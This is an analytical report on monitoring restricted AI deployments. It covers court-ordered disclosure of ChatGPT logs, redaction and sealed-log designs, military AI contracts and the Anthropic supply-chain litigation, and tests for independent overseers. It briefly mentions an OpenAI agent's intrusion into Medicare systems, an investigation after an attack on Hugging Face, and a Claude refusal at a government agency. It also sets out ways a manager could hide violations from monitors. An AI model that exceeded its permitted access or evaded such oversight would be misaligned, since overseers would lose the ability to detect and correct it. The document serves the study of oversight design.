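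The order affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, which was about newspaper articles. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and the ordinary API, but not Enterprise customers or those with zero data retention. If the welfare agency's tool had used the ordinary API, OpenAI would have had to keep caseworkers' questions about claimants.

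OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where the GDPR or a similar law applies. TechRound reports that OpenAI also preserved data linked to more than 90 websites the plaintiffs had named.

By then the two sides were arguing over a sample of chats. The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In a November filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the sample was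 unrelated to the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright.

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that even unrelated chats were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the newspapers. Stein accepted that users had a real interest in privacy, but considered it adequately protected by the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting how the parties handle evidence.

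Stein also pointed out that ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones the authorities tap. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the users consented to the later use. Someone who asks ChatGPT for advice about a divorce hasn't agreed to share the conversation with a newspaper's lawyers, and the conversation may also describe their spouse, who didn't submit anything to OpenAI.

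In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. OpenAI had generated these logs before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The two sides had to agree on how to protect users' privacy in the logs, according to *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

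In their July motion for sanctions, the newspapers allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because they no longer existed (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI had tools to search its logs while telling the court that it did not. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI denied violating the order or misrepresenting its ability to search. Whichever side is right, compliance with a preservation order is hard to check when the party bound by it also runs the deletion software.

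The court has not yet decided the main question of fair use. Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling, and The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* says nobody expects one before 2027.

Newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement sought people's chats as evidence, though OpenAI hadn't kept them for that purpose. A landlord suing the welfare agency, or a caseworker contesting her dismissal, might similarly demand the agency's log. The contract with the supplier can't prevent a court from ordering disclosure. Deleting entries on a fixed schedule limits what a court can demand, but the agency may have to suspend deletion once it expects a lawsuit.

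### Reading less of the log

An operator can reduce how much private information people read, but each method makes some violations harder to find.

*Redaction* removes names and other identifying details, but it can easily remove too much. An AI tool made over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, in the 20 million chats that OpenAI delivered in December 2025. News Plaintiffs quote Judge Wang as calling the result "unusable". Redaction can also leave enough detail to identify someone. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* describes a chat in which a user asked for help with a complaint to the police. Washington Post reporters found it in a much smaller collection. Removing the account details would not have hidden who wrote it, because the text contained so much personal information, including the names of children.

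Replacing names with consistent codes is a compromise, and Flock could have done this in its search logs. A reader who knows the area might still recognise a landlord, however. The welfare agency could use codes for the first review and reveal a name only when the reviewer explains why the name matters.

*Short retention with preservation on alarm* means deleting text quickly unless it triggers an alarm. At the loose setting, the agency's monitoring raises 1,093 alarms a month. Those requests take up about 4.4 MB of the month's 4 GB, so the agency could erase 99.9% of the text after 30 days. But this would also erase the seven violations the monitoring missed, so nobody could look for them later with a better classifier. A strict 30-day limit would also have destroyed the old records in which OpenAI found its agent's Medicare intrusion.

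*Aggregate analysis* shows people patterns in the log but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic described its system for this, Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A language model writes a title and a description for each group.
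4. The system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics were known, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The company also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own.

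Clio is much better suited to finding a new kind of misuse than to catching one caseworker. It shows only groups with a minimum number of users, and a lower minimum reveals more misuse but protects people's privacy less. Suppose eight caseworkers make 30 requests a month for background on landlords. With a minimum of 20 users, this group would never appear. With a minimum of five, it would appear and the agency could write a rule for such requests, but it would have to check the log to find out who made them.

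*Sealed logs* keep everything in encrypted form, and no single party can open them. The software encrypts an entry with a key K and divides K into shares. With Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, any two of three parties can recover the key. The software picks a random number r and a prime number p, and computes

f(x) = K + r × x (mod p)

"Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The supplier receives f(1), a staff representative f(2) and a court-appointed lawyer f(3). With K = 17, r = 5 and p = 97, the shares are 22, 27 and 32. Any two shares determine the line. For example, 27 − 22 gives r = 5, and 22 − 5 gives K = 17. One share is consistent with every possible value of K, so it reveals nothing about K. Real keys use far larger numbers. If the staff representative refuses to open an entry, the supplier can ask a judge to order the lawyer to contribute the third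 share.

Ordinary software can't search encrypted text, so the classifier has to read each request before it is encrypted. Encryption then doesn't affect the classifier's alarms, but two parties must approve each time anyone reads a random sample or applies a new rule to old entries. Each entry should have its own key, because otherwise decrypting one flagged entry would give access to the whole log. Splitting the keys doesn't prevent two parties from misusing the log together, or a court from ordering its disclosure for another purpose, as in the ChatGPT case.

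### How strict the monitoring should be

The best argument for strict monitoring is that the people it protects can't protect themselves. A landlord may not know that the agency holds information about him, and will probably never learn that a caseworker compiled it. Caseworkers can already read the files, so recording that one of them read them exposes the landlord only a little more. That record may also be the only evidence he could ever use, so erasing it early for privacy reasons would mainly protect the caseworker.

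Supporters of strict monitoring can also point to the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after flagging it for concerning behaviour but did not notify the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself. The province is suing OpenAI and claims that the company's human reviewers had advised notifying the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI maintains that the conversations did not show an imminent and credible risk.

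OpenAI had already found the first account, so more recording would not have helped there. The case is a better argument for clear rules on when to act on an alarm than for more recording. Stricter checks might have caught the second account she opened afterwards, but linking accounts to one person means collecting more data about all users.

Privacy regulators need logs too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, and has ordered OpenAI to hand over records that include the shooter's interactions. OpenAI is challenging the order in court.

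The best argument against strict monitoring is that nearly everyone it records has done nothing wrong. Of the agency's million monthly requests, 999,900 are permitted, and each adds to a collection that someone could steal, leak or demand in court. On 3 December 2026, a US judge ordered most of Van Rootselaar's conversations to be made public, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The judge rejected OpenAI's privacy arguments and let the parties hide only instructions for making weapons and one person's name, though they may still propose redactions to the complete logs. The public's right of access to court records also applies in ordinary lawsuits, not just in cases like this one, where few people will object to publication after eight deaths.

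Monitoring can also deter legitimate use. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013. That study concerned private reading, whereas caseworkers already expect some supervision at work. But compulsory retention kept some organisations from adopting Anthropic's newest models.

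At the welfare agency, a caseworker who avoids the tool and searches by hand loses about three minutes, or $3 at $60 an hour. If monitoring prevented half of the 100 forbidden profiles, it would avoid $250,000 of harm a month. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, lost time would outweigh that benefit only if caseworkers avoided the tool for more than about 83,000 permitted requests, or 8% of the total. The cost would be higher if some caseworkers skipped the search altogether and missed something that entitled a claimant to more money.

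On these figures, the agency should record every search, but let people read the text only after an alarm or as part of a random sample. The case for recording everything is weaker for a public chatbot, because its users confide far more about themselves and have no employer's files to protect. The agency can check its estimate by comparing requests per open case before and after it announces the monitoring. A fall of 8% would be easy to see, although some of the missing requests might be forbidden ones.

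## Who should control the monitoring

Whoever controls the monitoring of a restricted AI system can decide whether anyone learns of a violation. This control consists of at least five powers, and different parties can hold them.

| Power | How its holder could hide a violation | Who might hold it at the welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the detection rules | Leave the forbidden use off the list, or set the threshold too high | The agency and the supplier, jointly |
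| Holding the log | Delete entries or refuse to hand them over | A company that works for neither |
| Reading the log | Pass over the entries that matter | The agency's reviewers, with an outsider rereading a sample |
| Judging a breach | Call a forbidden use permitted | Someone whom neither side can dismiss alone |
| Switching the system off | Leave it running | The supplier, once someone else has found a breach |

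A party that can either read the log or switch the tool off, but not both, can do less damage. If the supplier can read the log but can't switch the tool off, it can't use a trivial violation to press the agency for a higher fee. Microsoft, by contrast, could disable Unit 8200's storage but had promised not to read what was in it.

Splitting the powers also slows changes to the rules. Suppose reviewers discover that caseworkers are profiling landlords through their tenants' files, and the main monitoring rule doesn't detect it. If the agency and the supplier must both approve a new rule, a manager who wants the profiles can stall it for months. The contract could let either side tighten a rule alone but require both to agree before loosening one. It could also cap the number of alarms so that the supplier can't overwhelm the reviewers.

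### Three arrangements for classified military use

The US Department of War has bought AI models from several companies for classified work, and the companies' powers over monitoring differ widely.

Anthropic has almost no control over the monitoring of Claude at the U.S. Department of Defense. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company can do little about a breach, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and the scoring software can't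 block anything.

In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical control over it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*. The company needed to show that it couldn't sabotage the military, and its best evidence also showed that it couldn't supervise the military's use of the model. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

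OpenAI claims much more control. It runs its models in the cloud and says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and classifiers around the model. It writes and updates the classifiers itself and argues that this makes its limits more enforceable than those of companies that rely mainly on a usage policy. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

Google reportedly gave up more than OpenAI. It amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026 to allow classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a report in The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that the company "can't veto usage".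 Google says it still holds that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

| Power | Anthropic, on undisputed court evidence | OpenAI, on its own account | Google, on press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Claude Gov scores prompts but can't block them | OpenAI writes and updates the classifiers | Google adjusts its filters when the government asks |
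| Reading the results | Anthropic can't | OpenAI can, though the published clauses don't define how much | Not public |
| Judging a breach | The department, at the time of use | The department, at the time of use | The department, if Google has no veto |
| Switching off | Anthropic can't alter or shut down a deployed model | OpenAI can terminate the contract | Google can't veto a use |

The evidence behind the columns varies in quality. The government at first contradicted Anthropic's account in court but then backed away, and Lin treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. Nobody has tested OpenAI's account in court, and the reports about Google rely on people who had seen or heard of a contract that isn't public.

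Even on OpenAI's account, the department judges whether a use is lawful. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions". She also asks what happens if OpenAI's filters block a use that the law permits, since the contract allows "all lawful purposes". A January 2026 memo suggests the department's answer. In it, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

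### What the released contracts show

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained by suing the government. The documents could have shown how much OpenAI is able to check, but according to the article, the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February. Readers therefore can't tell from that section whether OpenAI may read prompts, whether the Pentagon must answer its questions, or who receives reports.

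The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight rights, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts on classified deployment.

The readable parts describe engineers whom OpenAI places inside the military to help government employees set up and use the system. The military can send these engineers to "warfighting support settings". OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but an engineer whose job is to make a system useful to a commander is badly placed to report that commander. OpenAI does say that safety researchers will be involved too.

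A second dispute is over how often the model refuses requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted that. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the wording. The February contract has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

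Whichever version is right, a low refusal rate would make monitoring more important, because more of the protection would depend on somebody reading the record afterwards.

### The Anthropic litigation

In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded by declaring the company a *supply chain risk*, a designation that lets it exclude a supplier from defence contracts. Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The last date below comes from Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The others come from Lin's order, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) and the Civil Rights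 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
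| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Lin, in California, blocks the government's measures for the time being |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refuses to suspend the designation under the other statute |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
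| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. She rejected the claims against some of the agencies and a claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. The department can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

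Much of Lin's reasoning depends on what Anthropic could do to a deployed model. On 17 March Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in updates. Lin found that Anthropic can't change a deployed model. To update Claude Gov, it has to train a new model, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

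The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had no access after deployment but still found a risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute before Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the statute before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person". The majority held that the second statute requires no hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

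Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority also relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The first incident seems to be an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had discounted that episode because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic fixed the problem. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent too.

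The two rulings can stand together because they concern different statutes. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court is likely to take the case, since it has reversed several rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the department has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete. But in late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

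Neither court decided who should monitor military AI. In her March ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin wrote that who decides on safe uses is a public policy question "not for this Court to answer". The D.C. Circuit's reasoning still matters in negotiations over monitoring, because if the mere ability to influence a model makes its supplier a risk, a supplier that runs live classifiers poses a bigger risk than Anthropic did. The department accepted live classifiers run by OpenAI, but it could use the D.C. Circuit's ruling as leverage against a supplier whose oversight became inconvenient.

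### Whether a company should supervise the state

The government's strongest argument applies to any AI company, not just Anthropic. A company that watches lawful military action and can stop it exercises a public power that voters did not grant and cannot revoke. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, compares this to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 fighter and then choosing its missions. He asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a later president whose AI supplier, say xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief in support of Anthropic, which gives his concession to the government some weight.

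The practical argument against company control is that it could delay operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the department to phone them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. But if a commander did have to call, the company would be judging a breach in the middle of a battle, with less information than the commander. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's side, similarly objects to the "operational uncertainty" this creates.

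This is a strong case against letting a supplier judge how the system is used or switch it off, but a weak one against letting someone outside the department hold or read the log. A cleared official who read the log a month later and reported to Congress could not veto anything. That official would add some risk of leaks, but the department already accepts that risk with OpenAI's engineers.

The suppliers can answer that if nobody outside the department can check a limit, they have only the department's word that it is being followed. The department interprets the law, holds the records and can classify anything embarrassing in them. Its lawyers have also interpreted the law permissively. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location data without a warrant and that the agency's lawyers approved. The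 department could therefore keep a promise of lawful use and still do much of what the red lines seem to forbid.

The answer shows that someone outside the department should check, but it doesn't show that the supplier should. A supplier with a contract worth up to $200 million has a reason to overlook a violation, and a rival may be willing to ask fewer questions. Altman told staff he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and predicted that at least one competitor would offer to do whatever the government wanted. The public also has to trust the supplier's account of its own powers. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he didn't believe the contract contained one of the limits OpenAI had described. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but publishing the clause would show whether he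 is right.

Tillipman considers both positions inadequate because a contract can't replace a statute. A contract binds only the parties that signed it. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor that disputes a use must normally keep working and claim money later. Under the more flexible "other transactions", it has a disputes procedure only if it negotiated one. Termination comes after the disputed use and may not be available at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. She concedes that filters run by the supplier, unlike a contract, might stop a violation as it happens, but only for as long as the department tolerates them.

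Rozenshtein adds that a supplier's refusal can't restrain the government for long, since the government can buy from someone else. Only a statute would apply to every supplier and survive a change of president.

Their argument is the best of the three, but a statute needs monitoring as much as a contract does. Suspected breaches of Illinois's licence-plate law, for example, were discovered only when outsiders read the logs. A military AI statute would have to specify who holds the logs and who reads them. Congress could name the department's inspector general, who already reports to Congress but whom the president can dismiss. Congress's intelligence and armed services committees would be harder to remove, but they have few staff to read logs.

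In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing such rules. One proposal at the time, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's recommendation. A log of just the recommendation and approval times could show whether the military complied, but not whether the operator spent those seconds considering the recommendation.

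### Assessors, auditors and embedded evaluators

Having someone other than the operator or supplier do the monitoring avoids some of these conflicts. How many it avoids depends on who chooses and pays the monitor, what the monitor may see, and who receives the findings.

In cases like Rite Aid's, the FTC usually has the company hire and pay an independent assessor but can reject its choice. The company must give the assessor the relevant material, and the FTC can obtain the reports. An assessor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The assessments in the Rite Aid order also concern the company's information security, so they might not reveal a camera that secretly compared shoppers' faces with stored photographs. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, less than two years into the five-year ban, so the arrangement can't be tested for the full term.

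A US federal judge can appoint a *special master*, an outsider who investigates or supervises compliance and reports to the judge. The parties usually pay, but the judge chooses the master and sets the master's fee and powers, so neither party can end the work by withholding money. The Amsterdam court's order against X.AI appoints nobody to this role, so Offlimits has to find any mistakes in the company's account from outside the company.

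Statutes can make audits routine, so that an overseer doesn't first have to prove that something is wrong. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, for example, provides for annual audits. Annual audits can miss records, however, if the audited organisation deletes them in less than a year. If the welfare agency erased the text of questions after six months, an auditor who came each December could read nothing that caseworkers had typed before June. The auditor should therefore draw a sample of the records every month and keep it sealed until the audit. Some visits should be unannounced, as with inspections of chips.

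California's register of AI auditors deals with auditor quality. Anyone can claim to be an AI auditor, and a customer who wants a clean report may prefer an incompetent one. A register lets customers and regulators see who is offering audits, and the state can use it to collect complaints. Registration doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please whoever pays. It also doesn't entitle the auditor to see anything, since that right has to come from another law, an order or a contract.

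*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside an AI company for a long period. In September 2026 Amodei proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges are voluntary, so either company can change the terms or withdraw.

The closest precedent is the investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. They depended on the company for records, and got most of the transcripts only after pointing out gaps in the first batch. An evaluator who stays for a year has far more chances to notice such gaps, but will learn little more than a visitor if the company still decides what to hand over.

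Evaluators who stay at a company for a long time may come to see the staff they examine as colleagues. Banking offers a partial remedy. The US regulator of national banks places examiners inside the largest ones, pays them from a levy on the banks, and can move them elsewhere. AI companies could similarly pay into a fund that someone else controls.

Embedded evaluators would do little to check compliance with the military restrictions. Anthropic doesn't see the department's prompts, so an evaluator there wouldn't either. To check how a customer uses a model, the evaluator has to be embedded with the customer or with whoever holds the customer's log.

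| Outsider | Who chooses and who pays | What the outsider may see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor under a typical FTC order | The company chooses and pays, and the FTC can reject the choice | Relevant material held by the company | The company, and the FTC |
| Special master | The judge chooses, and the parties usually pay | Whatever the judge's order allows | The judge and the parties |
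| Investigators at OpenAI in 2026 | OpenAI agreed to admit them, and they took no payment | Records that OpenAI supplied | The public, after OpenAI's review |
| Bank examiner | The regulator chooses and pays, from a levy on banks | The bank's records | The regulator and the bank |

### A test of independence

To test whether any monitoring arrangement is independent, assume that the head of the monitored organisation ordered the violation and wants to hide it. Then ask whether that person, without anyone else's agreement, could:

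1. change the detection rules
2. delete or withhold part of the log without leaving a trace elsewhere
3. choose what the overseer reads, or when
4. overrule the overseer's finding
5. dismiss the overseer or stop the payments
6. keep the finding from everyone who could act on it.

The test is deliberately harsh, because monitoring that works only when managers are honest will catch caseworkers but not the manager who gives them orders. The table applies the test to three possible overseers of the welfare agency, and each "yes" marks a way to hide the violation. The third overseer is an assessor whom the agency and the supplier jointly hire for three years.

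| Could the head of the agency … | Agency's own audit team | Supplier with a right to inspect | Jointly hired assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| change the rules? | Yes | No, if the contract lists them | No |
| delete or withhold entries? | Yes | No, if the supplier holds the signed roots and its own count of requests | No, if the assessor receives both |
| choose what the overseer reads? | Yes | Partly, by citing claimants' privacy | No, if the assessor is bound to secrecy |
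| overrule the finding? | Yes | No, but the agency can dispute it in court | No |
| dismiss the overseer? | Yes | Yes, by not renewing the licence | Not before the three years are over |
| hide the finding? | Yes | No, but the supplier may keep quiet to save the contract | No, if the data protection authority gets a copy |

The audit team fails every question, but it is still useful because caseworkers may commit most of the agency's violations, the head would like to catch them, and the team knows the work better than any outsider. The supplier does much better but fails the fifth question, and its fear of losing the customer weakens its answer to the sixth.

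The assessor passes if the contract contains all the terms in the last column. The work needn't be expensive. Suppose the head tells the agency's reviewers to dismiss 20 alarms about profiles she ordered. If the assessor rereads a random tenth of the month's 1,093 alarms, the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). The rereading takes 27 hours and costs about $4,100 at an assumed $150 an hour, which is less than the $5,000 cost that the agency and the supplier assign to a single missed profile.

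Reviewing past alarms won't reveal a profile that never triggered one, so the assessor should also run the planted tests and compare the log with the supplier's bill. The head could still have someone copy the files to a separate system and compile profiles there, where no overseer of this tool would see them.

The supplier may want an assessor who stays quiet about problems as much as the agency does, since it would lose a customer in a scandal. If both of them decide whether to rehire the assessor, one who finds no problems has a better chance. The contract could have the data protection authority choose the assessor, if the authority is willing, or limit each assessor to a single three-year term.
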